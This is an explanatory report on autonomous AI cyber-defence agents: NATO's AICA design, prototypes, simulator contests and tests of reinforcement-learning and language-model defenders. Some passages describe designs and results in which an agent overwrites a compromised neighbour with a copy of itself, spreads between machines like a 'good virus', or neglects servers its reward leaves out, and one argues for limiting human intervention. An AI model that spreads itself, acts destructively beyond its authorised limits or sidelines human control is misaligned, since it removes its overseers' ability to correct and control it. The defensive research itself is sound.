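Machine speed helps most when the machine takes over the slowest step. In the 58-minute response, an AI assistant that cuts the investigation from ten minutes to one only reduces the total to 49 minutes, because the duty officer still needs 45.

Eubank seems to have reached a similar view. At the April exercise, the general wrote down 19 points for improvement and told reporters that "none of them are a product". They included staff, structure and how much risk to accept from AI agents. The exercise is not evidence that human defenders are too slow, because its scenario assumed an enemy whose attacks outpaced them.

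Attackers can generally organise more easily than defenders. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that one person can deploy offensive automation with very little infrastructure, while defensive automation has to fit into existing networks, pass tests and involve many offices. Defenders have good reason to keep some of the checks that delay them, because defensive software that crashes a logistics server during a deployment does the damage the enemy wanted, whereas an attacker loses little if its software crashes the target.

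The US Army wants to begin trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days, which is very quick for military procurement. At AISI's estimated doubling time, the tasks that an attacker's model can handle would become about 50% longer in 90 days. At that rate, a military that takes two years to approve a tool would be using it against attackers with much more capable models than when the approval process began.

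Organisations can also speed up decisions without changing who or what makes them. CISA recommends that they designate people who may take "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Eddy (2026), *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, covers the agency's call for faster containment and advance authorisation. A commander could decide on Monday, with legal and technical advice, which computers an analyst may disconnect and under what conditions. If an intruder gets in on Tuesday night, the analyst only has to check whether those conditions hold. The commander still spends 45 minutes on the decision, but does so before the intrusion.

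Prepared authority of this kind removes approval time from the inequality, leaving the time for detection, investigation and action. If those steps still take a person 13 minutes and the intruder needs five, the defender must prevent the intrusion, accept the loss or delegate the response to a machine. The Army is pursuing delegation in a pilot called Project Griffin, which seeks agents to act against threats too fast for human analysts, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

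The Army also wants administrators to be able to stop some of these agents' pending actions within seconds, and to reverse actions the agents have already taken. Reversal may prove more useful, because a person who is too slow to approve a response is usually too slow to notice a wrong one, understand why it is wrong and stop it. They may have plenty of time to reconnect a laptop afterwards, but they may be unable to restore data that an agent deleted without a backup.

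## How an agent defends a machine that is cut off

Even a quick cyber defender with time to spare can't help a vehicle they can't contact. NATO's design for a cyber defence agent starts from this premise. Kott and colleagues published it in 2019 as the reference architecture for an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). They assume a single vehicle, ship or drone that has, or may have, malware on at least one of its computers. The enemy may be jamming its radio, or its crew may be keeping radio silence so the enemy can't trace their signals. Either way, it can't send data to a central team or wait for orders.

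### How often the link fails

Neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to publish how much of the time its vehicles and drones are out of contact, so the evidence from the war is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that links fail often. Russia has a jammer, the Volna Kupol Garant, that targets eight channels of the Starlink satellite network at once, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026). A supplier can also cut the link, as SpaceX did in late January 2026 when it blocked the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without permission. Russian command and control then collapsed across the front. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports losses to electronic warfare, but its figure covers Shahed-type attack drones. These mostly steer by satellite navigation, so many of them may have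 lost their way without losing a link to an operator.

Other evidence suggests that links often hold. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that jamming of control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, although their video links remain vulnerable. The Starlink jammer fills six trailers and its strong signal makes it easy to find, which limits where Russia can use it. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in which operators killed five Russian soldiers with three drones and two armed ground robots. No Ukrainian soldier was nearby to protect the robots' computers, but the links must have worked for most of the attack for the operators to aim.

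A robot that needs an operator is of little use without a link, so a cyber defence agent has less to protect while the link is down. The agent matters more on machines that keep working without a link, such as a crewed vehicle under radio silence. These machines are becoming more common. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones can lock onto a target without a live connection to a pilot. Jamming the link no longer stops such a drone, so its owners can send it where nobody can reach its computer.

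A vehicle can also be cut off from its defenders without jamming. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023), the opening chapter of a book on these agents, says that malware may cut the vehicle's connection to its defenders or fake it. If the link is cut, the defenders at least know that something may be wrong, but a faked link can make the vehicle look healthy. The malware also controls when the vehicle is isolated, so a link that works 99% of the time doesn't protect the vehicle 99% of the time.

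### What commercial tools lose without a server

An EDR tool that loses its server may still block malware it recognises and quarantine files according to rules stored on the device, but it loses contact with the analysts who investigate alerts, plan a response and repair the damage. Kott calls most current tools watchers, because they do little to plan or carry out a multi-step response, and wants an agent that is also a "doer".

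In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) would put defensive agents on weapons, communications equipment and command systems in combat. They would leave office systems, and command systems in peaceful conditions, under central monitoring. They expect that an isolated vehicle's computers can be fully checked only at base.

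### One infected vehicle from start to finish

Kott and colleagues illustrate the architecture with a vehicle that has three important computers on an internal network. One controls the vehicle, one shows the crew their orders and the positions of friends and enemies, and one runs the radios. Mechanics plug in maintenance equipment that carries malware, which infects the control computer and becomes active on the battlefield.

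The agent's sensing function collects logs, network traffic and the results of file checks, and monitors the agent's own health. It detects nothing when the mechanics introduce the malware. When the malware later contacts the crew's battle computer, the agent records the connection.

The agent then estimates the state of the vehicle. It compares its observations with a model of normal behaviour, which should be easier to build for a military vehicle than for an office because most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters. The connection is abnormal, so the agent marks both computers as suspect. A changed file on the battle computer makes it more confident that this computer is infected. The malware next tries to infect the radio computer, and the agent detects the attempt but not its success. Finally, the vehicle begins to respond strangely, and the agent concludes that the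 control computer is very probably infected. The agent has missed two of the six events, and it underestimates the threat on the radio computer, which it would use to call for help.

The agent plans a response using two functions. One returns the actions possible in a given state, and the other returns the states that could follow each action, perhaps with their probabilities. Suppose the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed, and the agent has detected an unfamiliar radio transmission. It could do nothing, switch off one radio or shut down all the computers. For each option, it predicts what could happen next, then considers its options again from there. This produces a tree of possible futures that grows quickly. With 20 actions available at each step and three possible outcomes for each action, a five-step plan can unfold in 60⁵, or about 780 million, ways. The agent therefore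 has to ignore most branches, or use a neural network trained to predict good actions directly.

The agent chooses between plans by how well they meet its goals, and the weight of each goal depends on the situation. For example, it might give each plan two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well the plan serves the mission and one for how well it cleans the vehicle's computers. The mission score might count for 80% of the total in combat and 20% when the vehicle is parked.

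| | Mission | Clean computers | Total in combat | Total when parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the changed file from a backup | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Shut down all the computers | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The agent restores the file in combat but shuts everything down when the machine is parked. It also decides faster in combat, accepting one of the first plans it finds. Kott adds that an agent with too little time to plan may have to fall back on simple "if this happens, do that" rules, as a scripted agent does. An autonomous agent may therefore behave like an automated one in the emergencies that best justify autonomy.

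The agent needs administrator rights to carry out its plan. Each action should either finish or change nothing, so a failure doesn't leave a half-deleted program behind. The agent then checks whether the action ran and whether it had the intended effect, and adjusts the plan if either check fails. It can also slow the malware down with decoys, such as a fake password file that raises an alarm when something opens it.

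Before it does anything drastic, such as deleting a suspicious program, the agent may ask a command post whether to proceed. If no answer comes, it decides alone. It can also consult agents on other computers, which must first prove their identity and can then accept, reject or amend a joint plan. De Lucia and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which an agent detects malware after 0.2 seconds, and asks first the command post and then two neighbouring agents. It stops waiting at 10 seconds and blocks or diverts the malware's communications at 12. The timings are only illustrative, but malware that needed five seconds would have finished while the agent was waiting. To reduce this risk, an agent might take an easily reversible step at once and ask only about the rest.

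The agent can learn by storing each episode as a series of actions and observations, with a score for the outcome. In an example from Kott and colleagues, an agent has just taken two actions and has a target score of at least 0.75. It finds an old episode that began with the same two actions and scored 0.83, so it repeats that episode's remaining actions. This would work badly if the earlier episode succeeded because the enemy was weaker.

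They leave open whether an agent should learn during a mission. It could rely only on knowledge loaded beforehand, record what it sees for later study, or change its behaviour as it goes. The last option lets the agent adapt to new malware but makes it hard to certify. As they point out, an agent that has learned something is no longer the one that entered training, so testers need new ways to validate it, which they can't do in the middle of a battle.

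The agent tries to stay hidden throughout, because malware that finds it will try to destroy it. Hiding is difficult because the agent almost always has to call the operating system to read a sensor, and malware may intercept those calls. The agent could reduce the risk by collecting data only when it has to, but Kott and colleagues warn that it might then cut itself off from outside orders. De Lucia and colleagues propose placing the agent outside the operating system it protects, separated at the hardware level. It could then read the files without the malware seeing it.

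### The limits its designers set

An AICA may delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, and only within rules of engagement that people set. It may move to another friendly computer, but only under exceptional, specified conditions. While the link works, people keep control and can update its software. Theron and colleagues add that an agent in difficulty might ask a person for help or enter a fail-safe mode, and should destroy itself if nothing else is possible.

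The designers do not apply the first limit consistently. In the scenario by De Lucia and colleagues, which the architecture report reprints, the agent eventually receives an answer with an invalid signature from a neighbour. The agent concludes that the enemy has compromised the neighbour, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself, which is a destructive action on another computer. The architecture report also allows an agent to attack "under some circumstances", which it does not specify.

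Human control is limited even when the link works. Kott argues that a person who steps in during a fight with malware would probably make things worse, like a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car to avoid a pedestrian. Kott would instead have people shape the agent beforehand through its goals, training and tests, and adjust it later if it behaves poorly. The comparison is reasonable for a decision that takes less than a second, but it is weaker when the agent is going to restart an engine computer and the crew know they are about to come under fire.

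*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a newer and stricter proposal, would let agents in security operations centres act autonomously only if their actions are bounded, interruptible, recoverable and possible to reconstruct from evidence. A jammed, uncrewed vehicle would fail this test because nobody could interrupt its agent. The agent could still keep a log of its actions and a copy of everything it deletes, so that people can undo its mistakes later.

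### Whether the agent is a "good virus"

A "good virus" is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer to do something useful, such as remove malware. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that others have criticised and rejected this idea, but deny that it describes AICA. They argue that an AICA spreads only under explicit conditions, to authorised, cooperative computers. They also argue that the usual concerns don't apply to a military agent, because people could die without one.

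Authorisation is a fairly strong reason to distinguish an AICA from a virus. A virus normally enters computers without their owners' consent. An AICA can move to a device only if somebody has already installed a container, a closed-off space in which the agent runs. The container checks the agent's credentials before letting it in. This makes an AICA more like a software update, but a person usually decides when to send out an update. The agent in the 28-second scenario decides alone, based on one invalid signature, and an expired key on a healthy device might produce the same error.

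The military argument shows that an army might have good reason to accept a good virus, but not that AICA is different from one. The argument also no longer fits how AICA's designers describe it. In 2023, Kott uses self-driving cars as a main example and again denies that AICA is a good virus, but without claiming that it is only for military use.

De Lucia and colleagues are more worried about agents that spread too far. They cite the Morris worm of 1988, which spread across the early internet, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment and also infected computers elsewhere. They suggest requiring several devices to approve each move and having an agent delete itself if it finds that it has left its network, but they say these safeguards need more research. The denial is therefore convincing about consent, but it does not yet show that the agents can be controlled. An army could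 avoid much of the problem by storing a clean copy of the agent in protected memory on each device, so that no agent has to travel to replace another.

### Prototypes since 2019

Kott and colleagues expected development to take eight or nine years, in three phases. The first would produce an agent that could plan its actions and run on a small device, and would end by comparing the agent's plans with those of experienced human defenders.

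An international working group spent 2021 building a prototype, AICAproto21. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023), a chapter in the same book as Kott's, says the prototype could respond to a reported attack with a defensive action. But the group concentrated on the framework, tried only a narrow range of scenarios and left automated reasoning for later, so the prototype was a better demonstration of how an AICA's parts connect than of its intelligence.

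Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested an AICA prototype at a NATO exercise in November 2022. Six teams had to keep the computers and power grid of an imaginary military base running while attacking one another, and three of them had the prototype. All six kept their grids online, which can't show whether the agent helped. The prototype also advised people on what to do next, so the exercise didn't test whether an agent could defend a vehicle alone.

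The 2023 book also includes a case study of an agent for units at the front, where computing power is scarce and connections are poor or absent. Another case study describes "sentinel" agents, which monitor a system's interfaces to detect an attack and work out which part it has hit. More recent work often relies on reinforcement learning. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) builds on defence-funded research into military platforms that defend and repair themselves. It describes a simulated challenge in which five agents protect a network, though each can see only its own segment. Agents with broken links would face a similar difficulty.

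### Power and computing on small devices

An agent's computer draws power from the machine the agent protects. If a drone needs 200 watts to fly and its battery lasts 30 minutes, an extra computer that draws 20 watts would shorten the flight to about 27 minutes, even if it weighed nothing. The computer would shorten battery life proportionally much more on a ground robot that waits in hiding. If the robot draws 5 watts while it waits, a 500 watt-hour battery lasts 100 hours, but only 20 hours with the same computer switched on throughout.

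Memory is also limited, and an AICA has to store a model of the vehicle, a record of past events and a repertoire of actions. Kott and colleagues point out that a larger agent is also harder to hide. Engineers can load a finished model before the mission to save computing power, but they then have to keep it up to date. AICAproto21 runs as several containers at once, which made it quick to build and easy to expand, but Blakely and colleagues expect this design to burden low-power machines such as drones. They ask whether a single, purpose-built program would save enough resources to justify the extra work.

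Another approach is to train a small agent to imitate a large one. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), at the Royal Military College of Canada and partner institutions, tried this in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The large agent was a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), trained partly on cybersecurity data. The small one was a reinforcement-learning agent with 64,910 parameters. The large agent would take up 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, while the small one would need about a quarter of a megabyte at four.

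The student learned by defending a simulated company network. At each step, a program described the network to the teacher in words, the teacher recommended an action, and the student had to take it. The training software also adjusted the student's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the student, on its own, would choose the teacher's action *a* in state *s*. The loss is zero if this probability is 100%, 0.7 if it is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. After 240 episodes, each a simulated attack, the student acted without the teacher.

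The student agent performed about as well as its teacher, and better than an agent that had learned only by trial and error. Tholl and colleagues then gave the trial-and-error agent 50,000 episodes to catch up. Its average score sometimes rose above the student's but didn't stay there.

Some students also continued to learn from the simulator's score while the teacher's influence faded. These students got worse, and none of seven changes to the training method made them consistently better than the teacher. This result is a reason for caution about agents that learn during a mission, although it comes from one simulator and one kind of learning.

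The method also worked fairly well on nine other simulated networks, with 4 to 12 computers. But on the seven-computer network, the trial-and-error agent overtook the student after about 700 episodes, and on four others it had roughly caught up by about 1,250. The researchers trained a separate student for each network, so the experiment doesn't show that a student trained on one network can defend another. An army would probably have to train the agent at base for the vehicle's network, and perhaps retrain it after engineers changed the network.

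Tholl and colleagues note that the simulated attacker was simple, that the network had less harmless activity than a real one, and that a student can inherit its teacher's mistakes. A vehicle would also have to run more than the small student. The student chooses actions from a tidy summary of the network's state, which other software on the vehicle would have to produce from logs, traffic and file checks, using the same battery and processor.

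## How well autonomous defenders perform

In 2018, Kott conceded that the AI of the time could not do a cyber defender's job. Since then, software has become good at finding and repairing flaws, and trained agents often hold off attackers in simulated networks. But tests on realistic networks are few and small, and nobody seems to have published a test of today's best models defending a network against an attacker of similar ability.

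### Finding and patching software flaws

The first large public test was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which held its final in Las Vegas in 2016. Seven programs competed without human help. Each had to run the same set of services, find flaws in them, patch its own copies and attack its opponents' unpatched ones. A patch that broke or slowed a service cost points. Dotterrer and colleagues write that the programs relied on techniques such as fuzzing (feeding software odd inputs until one causes a crash) and that their methods did not carry over to varied software and networks. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and finished last.

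DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was closer to real work. The seven finalists combined language models with older techniques and searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA announced that the systems had together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152.

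These results are good evidence that machines can patch software quickly and cheaply, presumably including the software on a drone, but much weaker evidence that they can defend a live network. A patching system works on a copy of the software. It can rerun the input that caused the crash to check that the patched program no longer crashes, then run the program's usual tests. If the patch fails, the system can try another without affecting any users.

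An agent on a live network has few of these advantages. Most of the alerts it receives are false, and no test can confirm that the intruder has gone. If it disconnects the wrong computer, somebody loses a working machine. An intruder can also move to another computer or hide while the agent is responding, which a flaw cannot do.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Most of the evidence about live defence comes from simulators. The most widely used is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym (a *gym* is software in which agents practise). CybORG has a simulation mode for fast training and an emulation mode that uses real virtual machines, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026). The attacker has to break into real software in the emulation, while a simulated break-in only changes the program's record of the network.

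The CAGE challenges are public contests built on CybORG. They come from TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* dates the first to August 2021 and the next two to 2022. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the first two involved defending a small company network and the third a network of drones. Frydman and colleagues point out that all of the challenges use only CybORG's simulation mode.

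CAGE 4 simulates the network of a defence company. Five agents defend different parts of it, and each has only a partial view. A game lasts 500 steps. Analysing a computer or setting up a decoy takes an agent two steps, removing malware takes three, and restoring a computer from a clean copy takes five. The team loses points when the simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker carries out its final, disruptive action.

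The attacker chooses its actions using a table of probabilities. For example, when it has just gained full control of a computer in a part of the network that it hasn't yet scanned, it has a 50% chance of looking for more computers, a 25% chance of degrading a service, and a 25% chance of carrying out the disruptive action. It chooses the next computer to work on at random.

Two defenders trained by reinforcement learning, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the standard for comparison because their developers released the code. KEEP represents the network as a graph of computers and connections. H-MARL Expert is hierarchical, with one part choosing the type of task and specialised parts carrying it out. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran both again and got average scores of about −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert, where scores nearer to zero are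 better. These results were close to the published figures.

H-MARL's score is about a third better mostly because it orders fewer restores. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a computer, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. In a paired comparison, this penalty accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders. Ordering fewer restores is not the same as keeping intruders out, though it is a real advantage if restoring a computer interrupts somebody's work.

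The penalty also applies to orders that have no effect. If an agent is still busy with one action, the simulator silently discards the next but still deducts the point. H-MARL normally checks whether its agents are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, H-MARL's score fell from −136 to −282, although the simulator carried out the same actions in all 100 games.

Small differences in score may also be due to chance. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the scores of two identical copies can differ by up to 15 points over the same 100 games. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are less than five points apart.

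Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times, after repairing some faults in its training program, and the new versions scored −190, −219 and −317. An army that retrains an agent for each type of vehicle can't assume that every version will be as good as the one it tested first.

A score also does not show how often the defender is wrong. Only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct by its developers' own criterion. On a real network, each incorrect restore could wipe a computer that somebody was using.

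### Language models against trained agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has to be retrained when the network it defends changes. A language model might avoid this, because it can read a description of a network it has never seen. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) compared the two approaches in Cyberwheel, a simulator from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

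Their defender has two levels. Every five steps, a planner chooses which part of the network to protect. At every step, an executor sets up a decoy there, isolates a computer or does nothing. The researchers trained a new pair of agents for each of three network sizes. They then replaced first the planner, and later both levels, with a language model that had no training for the task. The table gives the share of steps on which the attacker disrupted its target, for the strongest of the six language models, Llama-3.3-70B.

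| Computers in the network | Trained planner and executor | Llama planner, trained executor | Llama planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.22% | 16.45% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 5.10% | 3.20% | 0.05% |
| 1,010 | 15.20% | 9.25% | 0.00% |

The language model did far better than the trained agents when it controlled both levels, especially on the largest network. When it served only as the planner, it helped little, and on the smallest network it made the results much worse. On the largest network, three different language models used as planners got the same results to two decimal places. Either they all chose the same targets, or the trained executor behaved the same way whatever target it received.

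Neither size nor specialised training guaranteed success. With a 3-billion-parameter model defending the largest network, the attacker disrupted its target on 14.10% of steps. A 70-billion-parameter model adapted for cybersecurity limited disruption to 0.05% of steps on the smallest network, but the figure rose to 11.60% on the largest. A general 32-billion-parameter model kept it at or below 0.60% on every network.

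Doppalapudi and colleagues say they tested each defender in 20 games of 100 steps with the same random seed. Any percentage of those 2,000 steps must be a multiple of 0.05, but several of the figures for the trained agents, such as 1.22%, are not, so they seem to come from a different set of games. Using a single seed also makes it hard to tell how much of each result was luck.

The results don't include how many healthy computers the defender isolated. A defender that cut off all 15 computers in the small network would stop the attacker but leave nobody able to work. On the largest network, it could isolate at most 100 of the 1,010 computers, because it has only one action per step. The simulator penalises needless isolation, but the researchers report only how often the attacker succeeded or failed. Llama-3.3-70B may have been careful as well as effective, but the published figures don't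 show whether it avoided needless isolation.

### A language model as a teacher

The best language model in that experiment ran on a data-centre processor, which most vehicles can't carry. One way round this is to use the large model only during training. Tholl and colleagues had a small agent copy a language model's choices. In *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026), the small agent instead always makes its own choice and gets a small bonus if the language model would have approved.

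During training, software picks out recent moments when an intruder spread to a new computer and the defence went badly. It describes them in words to the language model, which recommends an action for each affected computer, such as removing the malware. If *r* is the normal reward for a step, the agent then trains on

adjusted reward = *r* + 0.01 × *w*

where *w* is 1 if the agent chose the recommended action, a smaller number if it chose a related one, and 0 otherwise. Bad advice can therefore do only limited harm. After training, the agent works without the language model.

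Martinez and colleagues compared this with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on the first two CAGE challenges. Both challenges use a 13-computer network. Of the two scripted attackers, one heads straight for the most important server and the other wanders through the network.

| Average final score | PPO alone | PPO with advice in training |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct attacker | −25.9 | −22.3 |
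| CAGE 1, wandering attacker | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, direct attacker | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, wandering attacker | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice helped most early in training. Against the wandering attacker in CAGE 2, the advised agent led by 41 points after 100,000 training steps but by less than two after 300,000. The early lead would be useful to an army that often has to retrain agents quickly. However, the researchers adapted the language model's instructions to each type of attacker, which an army could do only if it knew which type it would face.

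### When the score leaves out what matters

An agent trained by reinforcement learning protects whatever its reward tells it to protect. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, show what can happen when the reward omits something. In CAGE 2, the reward for a step is

reward = −0.1 × (*h* − 1) − *s* − *b* − 10 × *i*

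Here *h* is the number of ordinary computers the attacker holds and *s* is the number of servers. The term *b* is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and *i* is 1 if the attacker carries out its disruptive action. The defender therefore loses 1.4 points per step when the attacker holds five computers and one server. Restoring the server loses the defender one point but saves one on every later step, so it soon reduces the total loss.

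The researchers added three critical servers, for sign-in, data and a website, and deliberately left them out of the reward. The trained agent protected the operational server, which was included in the reward, and neglected the other three. Those three servers suffered about as much damage as under an agent that only watched.

A commander may change priorities during an attack, when there is no time to retrain the agent. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore mix the agent's choices with those of a second policy, which favours actions that protect the neglected servers.

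π(*a*) = (1 − α) × π_trained(*a*) + α × π_priority(*a*)

Each π is the probability of choosing action *a*, and α sets the weight of the new priority. If the trained agent has a 10% probability of restoring the database server and the second policy has a 60% probability, the combined probability is 35% when α is 0.5.

With α at 1, nearly all actions served the new priority on networks of 16 to 61 computers, but the original score got worse. Retraining with a bonus for the critical servers worked well on the smallest network and failed on the largest ones. A third version switched to the new priority only after an attacker had hit a critical server. This avoided constantly worsening the original score, but the version always responded after the attacker had done some damage. All these versions depend on somebody naming the critical servers first, and a headquarters may not have an accurate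 list.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when an agent trained in a simulator is put on a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides it into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated and real networks. The second comes from how researchers turn defence into a task for the agent, including what it can observe, what it can do and what earns a reward. Training on a perfect copy of a brigade's network would close the first part, but an agent rewarded for the wrong things would still behave badly on the real network.

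Fixed inputs and actions are one cause. A typical trained agent has one input for each fact about each computer and one output for each possible action. In experiments by Mujtaba and colleagues, the number of possible actions rose from 178 with 16 computers to 673 with 61. An agent with 178 outputs can't select a 179th action, so adding a computer or a new defensive tool requires changing and retraining the agent. A brigade's network changes whenever a unit joins or a vehicle is lost.

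Dotterrer and colleagues call these fixed sizes a fundamental barrier, which is fair for the usual design but not for every agent. Llama-3.3-70B worked on networks of 15 and 1,010 computers without retraining, and some trained agents also transfer between networks. In the UK's defence research, agents trained on a nine-computer network won 88.4% of games on a 50-computer network, although the researchers treated this as an early result that needed confirmation.

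Simulated defenders also tend to get better information than real ones. Dotterrer and colleagues write that training environments assume complete information about the network. CAGE 4 agents have only a partial view, but the information they get is tidy, whereas a real defender has to work with late, missing and contradictory data. The CAGE 4 audit by Rice and colleagues gives an idea of how much good information helps. They added a simple script that had an exact list of the computers the attacker held and ordered the agents to restore them. Against a harsher attacker, the script recovered 59% of KEEP's additional losses and 67% of H-MARL's.

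That harsher attacker shows how much a defender's score depends on its opponent. It has the same techniques as the standard one, but it takes control of computers faster, returns more often to those it already holds and spends more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since an attacker that does more damage would lower any defender's score. Of eight other unfamiliar attackers that the researchers tried against KEEP, seven did less damage than the standard one, though an army can't count on its enemy choosing one of those.

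A realistic network also needs ordinary users, because without them an agent may learn to stop attacks by blocking everybody's traffic. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues at the defence company Thales therefore built a gym in which simulated users browse websites and open shared files on an emulated network (*Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, 2026).

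They have so far used it to test an intrusion detector, which would supply information to a defending agent, but not a complete agent. They measured the detector by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On traffic like that in its training data, the detector scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 when attacks became much rarer. But its score dropped to 0.27 when browsers flooded the network with harmless failed requests to look up an internet address, even though the attack had not changed. If a change like this can cause the detector to make mistakes, an agent that relies on it may disconnect safe computers or fail to act on compromised ones.

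### Tests on real and emulated networks

To test a simulator-trained agent on a real network, researchers need software that converts network events into the agent's categories and the agent's choices into commands. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes such an interface and notes that most work with these simulators never takes this step. According to *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), some researchers who have tried report that agents succeed in as few as 66% of cases after moving from simulation to emulation.

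That work proposes training on a realistic test network from the start. Real software is slow, so the agent uses its limited time there to learn a model of how the network behaves, then practises mostly inside that model. This should narrow the gap, though an agent can also learn the peculiarities of a test network.

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory Dstl funded from 2021, has tried reinforcement learning on several kinds of military system. In its most realistic published trial, an agent called VIRA trained in an abstract simulation and then defended a physical test network of sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. It responded to a real attack at machine speed, and the researchers judged its actions comparable to a human defender's. It blocked particular connections from infected machines instead of shutting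 the machines down. But in two of the three examples the programme published, VIRA dismissed an alert before it blocked the attack.

Another project simulated the computers that control a ship's propulsion and cooling. Its agents won more than 95% of games even when they received only 75% of the alerts. This is encouraging for vehicles with poor sensors, but missing alerts are easier to handle than false ones planted by an enemy.

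A third project compared a trained agent with a script written with the help of an expert with over ten years' experience. The agent did better in about half of the cases, so average performance alone gave the army no reason to prefer it. But the agent adapted quickly when the researchers added new defensive actions, whereas rewriting the script would have taken too much work. As of 2024, most of the programme's work was still in simulators, and the programme reported that the largest network its trained agents had successfully defended had about 20 computers.

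Frydman and colleagues tested their COHORT system on emulated networks with real firewall and router software. They counted a countermeasure as successful if the attack got less far when repeated and the network still passed two simple connection tests. 46.7% of COHORT's countermeasures succeeded, compared with 10.7% for a single agent using the same language model. Most of the improvement came from dividing the work between agents, and the rest from having one agent criticise another's work. Each attempt cost $0.47 and took about two minutes, an average of roughly a dollar and just over four minutes per successful countermeasure.

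COHORT's changes to individual computers, such as removing a user's permission to run a program, succeeded 63.3% of the time, but its attempts to filter traffic at a network device succeeded only 5.8% of the time. The filters usually failed because the rule was on the wrong device or came after another rule that let the traffic through. Such rules look right, so a human reviewer might miss the mistake, but repeating the attack reveals it. Even after COHORT combined several countermeasures, the average reduction in the share of successful attack steps levelled off at about 52 percentage points.

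COHORT leaves deployment to people, so it doesn't test defence during an intrusion. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) comes closer. Its language-model agents could read data from a small company network and block connections during an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. They contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others, the surrounding software rejected the agent's report because it wasn't in the required format, and in the last the agent decided not to act. Rejecting badly formatted reports is a sensible precaution, but here it left the attack uncontained. All 18 trials included an attack, so they don't measure how often the agents would block connections when nothing was wrong.

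Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to choose its responses on a live network.

### The best models have not yet met

The 2026 assessment by Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute is already partly out of date. They argue that attacking agents can't sustain long, multi-stage operations, and note that GPT-5.2 Codex scored zero on a benchmark of such operations. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken through a hardened simulated company network in every attempt, so this limit no longer holds in general. They also argue that attackers who face active defenders often get only one chance. This is still untested, because the simulated network had no defenders.

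They also conclude that defending agents face more fundamental technical obstacles than attacking ones. This conclusion is mainly about reinforcement learning, and it still holds for agents of that kind. Language models remove some of the obstacles, since they can cope with unfamiliar networks and give reasons for their actions, though the reasons may be wrong. But a defender still has to work continuously without disrupting the people it protects, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

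Published tests probably understate what current models could do as defenders. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and COHORT used GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model. A frontier model would presumably choose better countermeasures and make fewer formatting mistakes, but it would also face much better attackers than the scripts in these experiments.

There appears to be no public test of current frontier models defending a network against equally capable attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested strong attackers on networks without defenders, while tests of defending agents have mostly used scripted attackers. The two sets of results can't be combined to predict who would win. A scripted attacker that lands in a decoy continues with its planned steps, whereas a capable model might recognise the decoy, change its route and use the defender's reaction to learn what the defender can see.

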